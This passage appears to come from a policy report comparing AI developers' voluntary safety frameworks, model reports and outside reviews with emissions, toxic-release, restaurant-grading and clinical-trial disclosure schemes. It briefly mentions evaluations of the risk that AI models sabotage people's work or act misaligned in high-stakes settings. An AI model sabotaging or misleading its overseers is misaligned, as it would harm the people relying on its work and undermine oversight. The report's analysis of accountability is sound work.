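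Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores.

The frameworks are vaguest about how much risk is too much. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which users could trick a model into answering a dangerous request. OpenAI did set a numerical threshold for one danger, AI that improves itself: a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. An outsider with the right data could test that. The other frameworks typically use phrases like "meaningful uplift", which the company can interpret for itself.

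Scores for transparency about evaluation results ranged from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored 77% for promising to share summaries with the public, governments, its staff and its board, and to notify an authority if a model needed stronger protection. OpenAI and Microsoft scored 64%. Google DeepMind scored 43% because it aimed to inform governments in some circumstances but did not commit to publishing its results.

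All 12 companies scored zero on one part of this measure because none promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. If a developer can remove criticism from a review, readers cannot tell whether a favorable review was edited.

These scores measure published promises, so a company with a well-written framework would score well even if it ignored the framework, and a company with excellent practices would score badly if it didn't publish them. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, which Stelling and colleagues disclose. They scored Anthropic on its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

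### Revisions that companies do not spell out

Companies can change their voluntary commitments whenever they like. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much of this change companies disclose in their own explanations. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of the 12 companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven of the companies.

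Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, what triggered it, how binding it was or what followed from it. Zhu then looked for each material change in the changelog or announcement that came with the revision. These explanations identified some changes and their direction, referred to others only in general terms, such as a note that procedural commitments had changed, and omitted the rest. The strict measure counts a change as silent if it was omitted or described only in general terms, while the lenient measure counts only omitted changes.

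Eight of the 12 revisions came with an explanation. The other four were all by xAI, which published no explanations. The eight explained revisions contained 392 material changes, of which 252 (64%) were silent on the strict measure and 118 (30%) on the lenient one.

| Type of change | Material changes | Silent (strict) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 187 | 130 | 70% |
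| Strengthened | 54 | 28 | 52% |
| Newly added | 151 | 94 | 62% |
| Total | 392 | 252 | 64% |

For example, one of Google DeepMind's danger thresholds described AI that was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" research compared with 2020–2024. The next version dropped the number and referred only to "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. Anthropic made 86 material changes in its largest revision, in February 2026, and did not mention 27 of them in its explanation, even on the lenient measure. One of these removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

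Across all 12 revisions, Zhu found that 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments, and when these are included, the 230 changes make up just under half of all material changes. Companies were more likely to be silent about loosening old commitments than about adding new ones.

The study's main weakness is its coding. A Claude model first coded the changes, and other runs of Claude models checked the results. Zhu settled the disputes, and nobody else coded the changes independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also one of the companies studied. The models' codes often differed on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, so the 64% is less reliable than the 30%. The codes matched much more closely on the direction of changes. Zhu also released the texts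 and codes, so readers can check individual judgements.

Five of Anthropic's revisions came with a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, and Zhu treated these as having no silent changes. Readers of a redline still have to work out which edits matter, but they don't have to trust the company's summary. Producing one takes very little effort because word processors do it automatically. Zhu also found nine cases in which companies replaced a file without changing its version number, two of them with material changes.

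### Missing, late and unconvincing model reports

In a framework, a company says what it will do, and its model report should show whether it did so for a particular model. Some models have been released without a report. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although Stelling and colleagues note that the company had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The model's scores on tests of hacking ability exceeded the limits in xAI's draft framework. xAI dropped those limits from the final framework, which it published in August 2025.

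OpenAI and Google have also had lapses, as Meta did with Llama 4. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card weeks later. Early users most need to know a model's risks, so even a thorough report is less useful if it is published after they start using the model.

A report can be published on time and still not support its conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, which explain at length why the company thinks its models are safe enough. In the first, a pilot covering Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic argued that the risk of the models sabotaging people's work was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR both the public draft and an unredacted one for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025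 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) also read an unredacted version of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, and thought that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly.

METR was much more critical of another report, from February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do the whole job.

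METR judged that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public sign that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research. A reader without METR's expertise had no good way to tell that the published evidence was too weak. Much of the underlying material was not public, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

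The terms of these reviews show why a promise not to interfere would matter. In September 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Claude Mythos 5.1 for its system card. It relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their entire review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But readers know this only because METR told them, and if Anthropic had vetoed the review, they would not have known it existed.

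### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR carry out a far more thorough check to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If each model helps to build the next, a developer's abilities could grow faster than outsiders can assess them.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined data on training, computing power, headcount and staff use of AI. It also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. But it neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), so it could not test whether the scores were right.

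METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

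The benchmark evidence alone is a weak basis for "about twice as fast", but METR also used internal evidence that readers cannot see. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow research down. Anthropic said it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

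METR negotiated the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. This is better than undisclosed redactions because readers know where the gaps are, but they still cannot check the conclusion. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

The team's independence was limited in other ways. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

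### What the August report left out

METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, so it could compare them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and other models, including some the company had not released. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

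From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was probably true as a best guess, but it left out the uncertainty that readers needed to interpret it. Grossman's apple seller, who may not lie, is allowed the same kind of vagueness, and a law against false statements would not have prohibited it.

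The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. After reading her colleagues' findings on the situation in October, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

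Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The second reason justifies keeping the details from competitors, because publishing methods for faster AI research would add to the risk METR was studying. But it does not explain why the public report could not include the sentence about plausibly exceeding a factor of two, since that sentence does not describe any methods.

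METR's assessment was informative despite the redactions. The Associated Press covered it in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026), and Mowshowitz observed that many people began to expect advanced AI sooner. But he also pointed out that six weeks earlier, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Readers seem to have given the finding more weight when it came from someone other than the developer.

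### Why developers prefer to report voluntarily

Developers can act quickly when they do not have to wait for a rule. METR published its assessment a week after its work at Anthropic ended, whereas the G7 and the OECD took 16 months to turn an agreed code into a questionnaire. Research methods and models change so fast that a form designed in 2023 would not have included a question about how much AI speeds up AI development.

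Developers also argue that they can be more candid in private. Anthropic says that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it gives evaluators deep access and lets them share reasoned conclusions. Legal liability makes public candour harder. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to change "we will" to "we may". But voluntary reporting does not remove this caution, since Anthropic included the more candid sentence only in the private version of its August report.

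The strongest argument for voluntary publication is that companies can improve the format as they learn. Anthropic's risk reports began as a pilot in 2025. METR criticised the February 2026 report and expected Anthropic to amend the public version. The August report added sections on unreleased models and on what the company redacts. Anthropic also began publishing redlines of its revisions when no law required them, but the same freedom let it publish its largest revision without one.

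Voluntary checks also cover only the companies that agree to them. For another METR study in 2026, described in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models. xAI, which had explained none of its framework revisions, was not among them. The four companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the public report.

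## Emissions registers and restaurant grades

The AI schemes are too new and too different from one another to show whether a legal duty makes disclosure more informative. Greenhouse gas registers offer a better comparison because the United States has had both a voluntary and a compulsory one. Researchers have also spent decades studying two other compulsory American schemes, one for toxic chemicals and one for restaurant hygiene.

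### The voluntary greenhouse gas registry

Congress created the Voluntary Reporting of Greenhouse Gases Program in 1992, and the Department of Energy ran it from 1994. Companies could report their emissions and any reductions, and many did. Anyone could read the reports. ES Magazine's *Voluntary greenhouse gas emission reductions continue to rise* reports that participants soon claimed to have cut or offset 212 million metric tons in a single year, up from 74 million in 1994. The participants included nearly all of the largest electricity generators.

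According to NRDC, an environmental campaign group, a hundred power companies had reported emissions reductions from more than 450 projects by 1999, but the industry was emitting over 400 million tons a year more than it had in 1990.

The Department of Energy's voluntary climate registry let a company report reductions even if its total emissions had risen. The company could report on the whole firm or on a single project. Grist's *Some disturbing findings on the U.S. DOE’s voluntary climate registry program* explains that it could measure reductions against any year from 1987 to 1990, an average of those years, or a hypothetical level. Suppose a utility used to emit 100 units, built a new coal plant and now emits 110. If it had also installed a more efficient turbine that saved 3 units, it could report only that saving without writing anything false.

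The economists Eun-Hee Kim and Thomas Lyon could check the reports because utilities also had to tell a federal energy regulator how much fuel they burned. A company officer had to certify those figures, an accountant had to certify them independently, and false figures could lead to penalties. No power company could yet capture carbon at a viable cost, so the fuel determined the emissions:

emissions = fuel burned × carbon content of the fuel × 3.7

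Multiplying the weight of carbon by 3.7 gives the weight of carbon dioxide. Coal contains about 1.8 times as much carbon as natural gas for the same heat, so a utility that burned more coal could not hide the resulting emissions.

*Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) found that participants in the registry, as a group, reported reductions while their emissions rose. According to Grist, 323 of the 550 reports in the study came from companies whose emissions had increased. Emissions from companies that stayed out of the registry fell. This is the opposite of what unravelling predicts, and a reader who took silence as bad news would have been wrong about these utilities.

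Participants tended to be large companies under strong regulatory pressure, and they had reasons to take part besides having good results. Consultants advised that voluntary action might delay regulation. Companies could also hope that a future law would reward early reductions. Lewis (2025) recalls in *Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations* that in 2002 the White House promised transferable credits for real reductions. The Department of Energy decided in 2005 that it had no authority to award them.

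None of this shows that the registry made emissions worse. Large utilities might have increased their emissions anyway, and Kim and Lyon found that taking part had no significant effect on carbon intensity. *The Performance of Voluntary Climate Programs*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, reports slightly more favourable results. Participants' electricity costs fell by 4–8% for at least three years, but their fuel costs did not clearly change, and energy costs are only an indirect guide to emissions.

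The reports were also wrong in both directions. In a later study of 54 participating utilities, Kim and Lyon (2014), in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, measured the error as

X = (R − A) / R,

where R is the reduction a company reported and A is its actual reduction. An accurate report gives zero. The utility in the example above reported 3 when its true reduction was −10, so X = 13/3, or about 4.3. Many companies exaggerated, but many others understated their reductions, which gives a negative X. Kim and Lyon's explanation is that growing companies want regulators to think well of them, while companies under pressure from investors prefer not to advertise environmental spending. A sceptical reader therefore could not correct the reports by discounting them all.

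The department suspended the programme in 2011 for lack of money, and in May 2025 it proposed to repeal the rules.

### The compulsory programme

Since 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run a separate Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. Industrial sites that emit more than 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year must report their emissions for the year and cannot report on a favourable project instead. EPA publishes the figures. About 8,200 large emitters report (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*).

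*Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) found that sites cut their emissions by 7.9% after EPA published their emissions data. Sites had to measure their emissions and report them to EPA before the public saw any figures, so Tomar could separate the effects of measurement and publication. Measurement alone did not seem to reduce emissions, although Tomar describes that result as uncertain in another version of the paper.

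The evidence suggested that managers were mostly looking at each other's figures, according to SMU Cox, the business school where Tomar works. He had expected investors, campaigners and regulators to put pressure on the sites. A manager who learns that a similar plant emits much less knows that improvement is possible. Concern about future laws also seems to have motivated companies, since a plant that emits more than its competitors would suffer most from a tax or limit.

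Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, used a difference-in-differences design to compare the change in emission rates at power plants that had to report with the change over the same period at plants that did not. They found that reporting lowered emission rates by 7%. The effect was stronger at plants owned by publicly traded companies, which suggests that investors mattered more here than in Tomar's results.

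Some of the improvement was only apparent, because companies that owned plants on both sides of the reporting threshold shifted emissions towards plants that did not have to report. If a company moves 6,000 tons from a plant that reports to one that does not, its published emissions fall by 6,000 tons but its total emissions stay the same. The study's design also exaggerates the effect in such cases, because it compares a plant whose emissions have fallen with one whose emissions have risen as a result.

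Cheap natural gas was also replacing coal during these years. If large plants would have switched fuel faster than small ones anyway, part of the 7% is due to gas prices. Still, two studies with different samples and methods found reductions of similar size, so the programme probably caused a modest fall in reported emissions.

It is harder to say how much of the contrast with the voluntary registry comes from compulsion, because the compulsory programme also had a fixed unit, a fixed boundary and a federal agency that published the results in a comparable form. A law that required every company to report but let each one choose its own baseline might have produced 8,200 reports as misleading as the earlier ones. But a voluntary register with strict rules would probably have attracted fewer companies, and the managers in Tomar's study could compare themselves with their peers only because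 the peers had to report too.

The programme may not survive. In September 2025 EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 of the 47 source categories and to suspend it for most of the oil and gas industry until 2034. EPA (2026) argues that the programme has no material effect on the agency's core mission. In February 2026 EPA postponed the deadline for the 2025 data from 31 March to 30 October. Its *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) leaves the rest of the proposal to later decisions. Jones's *EPA Regulatory Plan Signals Emissions Shift* (2026) reports that the proposal was still not final on 13 October.

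Not all companies that have to report want the programme to end. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) describes how the oil and gas industry, which relies on the reporting system, tried to save it while weakening the rules on methane. Some states are expanding their own reporting requirements, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*. If the states choose different methods, companies will have more forms to fill in and readers will find it harder to compare the results.

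### The Toxics Release Inventory

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories with at least ten full-time employees must report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release into the air, water and land, and how much they send elsewhere as waste. They must report a chemical if they make or process more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or use more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. The list later grew from about 300 chemicals to around 800, and the EPA added other industries, including mining and electricity.

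The law does not limit the releases themselves. It also lets factories estimate them from data they already have, so they can comply without installing new monitors.

EPA first published the figures in June 1989. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) studied how journalists and investors reacted. Journalists were more likely to write about a company's toxic releases if its figures were high. For investors, Hamilton estimated how much each company's shares would normally have moved with the market that day and subtracted this from the actual change. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day of publication.

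That was a small loss for a large company, but it shows that the disclosure was informative. Share prices already reflect what investors know, so investors must have learned something new from the figures about likely clean-up costs, lawsuits or regulation. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later reduced their emissions more than others in their industry.

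Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and the late 1990s, and supporters of disclosure often cite this as proof that the inventory worked. Critics have questioned both the size of the fall and its cause.

Part of the fall came from changes in reporting rather than in pollution. Thomas Natan and Catherine Miller found in *Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?* (1998) that some factories had reported large reductions by reclassifying recycling as part of production, which they did not need to report. The reporting thresholds also exaggerated the decline. A factory that reduces its use of a chemical from 26,000 pounds to 24,000 can stop reporting, and its releases then seem to drop to zero. Lori Bennear estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that this could explain as much as 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

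Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared factories' reports with readings from EPA's air monitors. The monitors did not always show reductions as large as the factories reported. De Marchi and Hamilton also examined the first digits of both sets of figures. In many natural data sets, far more numbers begin with 1 than with 9, and the monitor readings followed this pattern. The factories' figures for lead and nitric acid did not, which suggests their estimates for those two chemicals were inaccurate.

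Some pollution also moved elsewhere. Madhu Khanna and colleagues (1998), in *Toxics Release Information*, found that chemical companies responded to stock market losses by releasing less waste on site and sending more off site. The total waste they generated hardly changed, though sending waste to a licensed treatment plant can still be better than releasing it into a river.

It is also unclear how much of the real reduction was due to disclosure. Researchers have no baseline, because the inventory has no data from before it began, and no natural comparison group, because every large factory in the covered industries had to join at once. In the same years, Congress tightened the Clean Air Act, an international treaty phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and EPA persuaded many companies to promise cuts in 17 priority chemicals. EPA used the inventory to choose targets and track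 progress for those voluntary cuts, so they too were partly a result of disclosure. The evidence from share prices is the best reason to think that publication itself changed what some companies did, but nobody can say how much of the national decline it explains.

Another problem is that the inventory measures chemicals by weight, so a factory that replaces 1,000 pounds of a mild solvent with 100 pounds of a much more poisonous one reports a 90% improvement. A common measure makes reporters easy to compare, but they can then compete to improve the number instead of reducing the harm.

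### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a letter grade after each hygiene inspection. A score of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. In most places restaurants had to post the grade near the entrance, where customers would see it before deciding to eat there.

Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) found that inspection scores rose after grading began and that customers responded to the grades. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Scores could have risen because inspectors became more generous, especially to restaurants just short of an A, so Jin and Leslie also examined hospital admissions, which inspectors could not influence. Admissions for food-borne illness in Los Angeles fell by 20% compared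 with the rest of California.

The result became one of the most famous in research on disclosure because it linked a grade card in a restaurant window to fewer people in hospital. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader repeated the analysis in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), using more years of hospital data and separate records of illnesses that doctors must report by law, and found that the 20% effect disappeared.

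The main reason was a salmonella outbreak, the largest in California's history, which struck the south of the state before grading started. Suppose Los Angeles normally has 100 admissions in some period but has 125 during the outbreak, while the north stays at 100 throughout. When the outbreak ends, admissions in Los Angeles return to 100, which looks like a 20% fall compared with the north even if grading did nothing.

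Ho and colleagues tested this explanation by applying the original method to other counties in Southern California as if they had also introduced grades in 1998. None of them had changed its grading, but the method found the same "effect" there. This is strong evidence against the claim about hospital admissions. Grading may still have prevented some illness, since most cases of food poisoning never reach a hospital and a small benefit would be hard to detect.

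The reanalysis leaves Jin and Leslie's findings on revenue largely intact. Diners probably did use the grades, and restaurants had a financial reason to earn better ones. It is uncertain whether better grades meant safer food. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), an earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, while in New York a restaurant's score on one inspection was a poor guide to its score on the next. Diners learn almost nothing from the grades if every restaurant has an A, and they are misled if the scores are mostly chance.

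### When readers and reporters respond

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, compared these and other schemes to find out why some worked better. In their account, disclosure works only if readers receive the information at a time and in a form that fits a decision they already make, and if it changes what some of them choose. The organisation that disclosed must then notice the change, connect it to the disclosure and have a reason to improve. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think that most mandated disclosure fails at one of these points.

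Fung, Graham and Weil treated restaurant grades as one of the leading examples of successful disclosure. Diners were already choosing where to eat, could understand a letter grade at a glance and could walk to the next restaurant. Owners would see the effect in their revenue. The reanalysis weakens the example but not the reasoning, because diners and owners may have responded to the grades as described while only the scores improved. Their account explains how disclosure changes behaviour, but whether that change does any good depends on how closely the published measure follows the harm.

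| Scheme | Common measure | Check on the data | Comparison | Who could respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary greenhouse gas registry | None; companies chose boundaries and baselines | None required, but researchers could use fuel records | Very difficult | Regulators and lawmakers |
| Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program | Tons of greenhouse gas per site | Standard methods and review by EPA | Between similar sites | Other companies, investors and lawmakers |
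| Toxics Release Inventory | Pounds of each chemical | Mostly companies' own estimates; some air monitors | Between factories and over time | Investors, journalists and neighbours |
| Los Angeles restaurant grades | Inspection score and letter | County inspectors | At the door | Diners |

Tomar's findings suggest that disclosure can have an effect without customers leaving, because the managers who reported on their plants also compared them with others. This matters for public bodies, whose users often have nowhere else to go. If two Dutch cities published the error rates of their welfare software in the same form, the city with the worse rate would learn that it could do better, and its council could ask why it had not. The national register's records do not include the figures needed for this comparison.

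The AI developers that most resemble the restaurants are those that sell mainly to businesses. But a business comparing two models' risks has no equivalent of the county inspector's score. It must rely on tests that each developer chose and reported, just as readers of the voluntary greenhouse gas registry relied on each utility's choice of baseline.

A common measure would also create incentives to game it. Companies shifted emissions to plants below the reporting threshold, factories stopped reporting chemicals once they used slightly less of them, and inspectors had reason to raise a score of 89 to 90. American agencies have a similar opportunity when they decide whether an AI system is "high-impact". Researchers detected much of this behaviour in the older schemes because they could compare the disclosures with other records, such as fuel purchases, air-monitor readings or hospital admissions.

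## Clinical trial registration and New York's hiring audits

Researchers who test a drug can make it look better than it is by measuring many outcomes and reporting only the favorable ones. Trial registration makes this harder. Before the trial begins, the researchers publish a record of the treatment, the patients and the main outcome they will measure, so readers can later compare the results with the plan. In the United States, most registration was optional at first. Medical journals then began to require it, and Congress did the same two years later.

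### Journals acted before Congress

In 1997, Congress ordered the government to create a public register of clinical trials, ClinicalTrials.gov. The campaign group Public Citizen explains that the law required records only for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases* (2005), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found in mid-2004 that drug companies had registered only 66% of the trials they had to register. The figure for trials funded by the National Institutes of Health was 95%.

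By then, hidden trial results had become a scandal. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) describes how GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit in 2004 for suppressing evidence that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. The medical news site MDedge reports that members of Congress introduced bills that October to require registration of all trials, with fines of up to $10,000 a day, but the bills did not pass.

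The editors of leading journals had already announced that, from 1 July 2005, they would not consider a paper about a new trial unless the researchers had registered the trial before enrolling the first patient. Trials already under way had until 13 September. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, found that the register grew by 73% in those five months, from 13,153 trials to 22,714. Some of the increase was a backlog of older trials, but the growth continued, and Public Citizen puts the total at more than 40,000 in 2007. Congress passed a much broader law in September of that year, so the register had roughly tripled before the law could have had much effect.

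The editors had two advantages over a regulator. They did not have to search for unregistered trials, because researchers who wanted to publish came to them. They also required registration before anyone knew how a trial would turn out, so a company that might want to publish a success had to register every trial that could produce one, including those that later failed.

The rule was less successful at getting companies to fill in the records properly. An entry such as "investigational drug" fills the field for a treatment's name but doesn't identify the treatment. Open Access News (2006) quotes a *New England Journal of Medicine* editorial that named Merck, GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer for such meaningless entries. Merck had corrected nearly all of its records by October 2005, but 21% of GlaxoSmithKline's and 11% of Pfizer's were still meaningless.

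The field for the main outcome matters more, because it holds the commitment that readers will later check. It was blank in 24% of the 2,670 records that companies added between May and October. According to HealthDay, the editorial reported that Novartis filled it in only 3% of the time and Merck 20%, while many of their competitors always did. The register's staff could not insist on a better answer for the journals' purposes. *ClinicalTrials.gov Scope Expanded* (Ripple, Tse and Zarin, 2005) explains that only the journals' editors could decide whether a record met their rule.

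Journals have not always enforced advance registration. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) covers 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers registered 698 of them in advance and published articles about 750, so journals published articles about at least 52 trials that had not been registered in advance. Those journals may not be ones that follow the editors' rule.

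### What an advance commitment adds

Suppose a drug has no effect, and each outcome in a trial has a 2.5% chance of seeming to show a benefit by luck. If the researchers measure k unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one looks good is

1 − 0.975ᵏ,

which is 22% for ten outcomes and 40% for twenty. Researchers who choose their main outcome afterwards can therefore report a success quite often with a useless drug. If they had to name the outcome beforehand, the chance would be 2.5%. The published result might look the same in both cases, but it is much stronger evidence in the second.

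Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for signs of this in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

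Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If neither of the two successes was among these 12, and the researchers had been free to present that measure as the main outcome, 14 of the 25 trials (56%) would have looked positive, almost the same share as before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin also tested some rival explanations for the fall. The share of trials using a placebo hardly changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after), so the fall doesn't seem to be due to newer trials comparing drugs with effective treatments, which are harder to beat than a placebo. Industry funding doesn't seem to explain it either, since companies had contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials.

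The comparison still cannot show that registration caused the change. All of the trials after 2000 and none of the earlier ones were registered before publication, so anything else that changed around then could be responsible. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves less for a new treatment to add, and that the institute had become more involved in running the trials. The sample is also small and comes from one funder.

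The register opened to the public in early 2000, but their tables show that 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then, some as early as 1991. Researchers could not have registered those trials at the start. Two of the trials were published in 2000, so they can have been registered only months before their results appeared. Registering partway through a trial still constrains researchers who have not yet seen the data, but it is a weaker commitment than the journals later demanded.

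*Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) found that only 33 of 120 very large trials, or 28%, significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. The success rate of the heart trials fell from well above that level (57%) to well below it (8%), so chance or the choice of treatments may account for part of the fall. It still makes sense to have researchers commit to a main outcome in advance, and in the 12 trials with other positive results they had plenty of chances to switch outcomes. How much of the fall is due to registration remains unknown.

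Frontier developers could make the same kind of commitment by publishing, before training a model, which risk tests they will run and what results would make them delay its release. If xAI's draft framework had not already been public, outsiders could not have noticed that the company had dropped its limits on hacking ability.

### The duty to publish results

The 2007 law also required sponsors (the companies and universities responsible for trials) to post a summary of the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. A sponsor that does not can be fined more than $10,000 a day. Detailed regulations did not take effect until 18 January 2017. They cover most trials of drugs and medical devices that the FDA regulates, but not the earliest safety trials or studies of behaviour. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial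 design, conduct, and results* (2025) reports that by July 2024 the register held more than 500,000 studies, most of them not covered by the law.

*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due under the new regulations. Sponsors had posted 41% of the results on time and 64% in total. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, and sponsors with many trials did much better than those with few, which suggests that many of the late sponsors lacked staff who knew the rules.

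The newer California study found results on the register for 46% of trials, but many of those trials were small and the law may not have applied to them. Within five years, researchers had made results public somewhere, usually in a journal, for 81% of the trials. When a trial's results section on the register is empty, the findings are therefore often available elsewhere.

The FDA has done little to enforce the deadline and does not appear to have fined anyone. It sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. Its most recent notices went to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026 (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

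The Bennett Institute at Oxford University runs a website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, that ranks sponsors and lists their overdue trials, with the number of days each is late. Its creators say they track compliance because the FDA does not do so publicly. They can do this without asking sponsors whether they consider themselves exempt, because whether the law covers a trial depends mostly on facts in the trial's record, such as its phase, location and product type.

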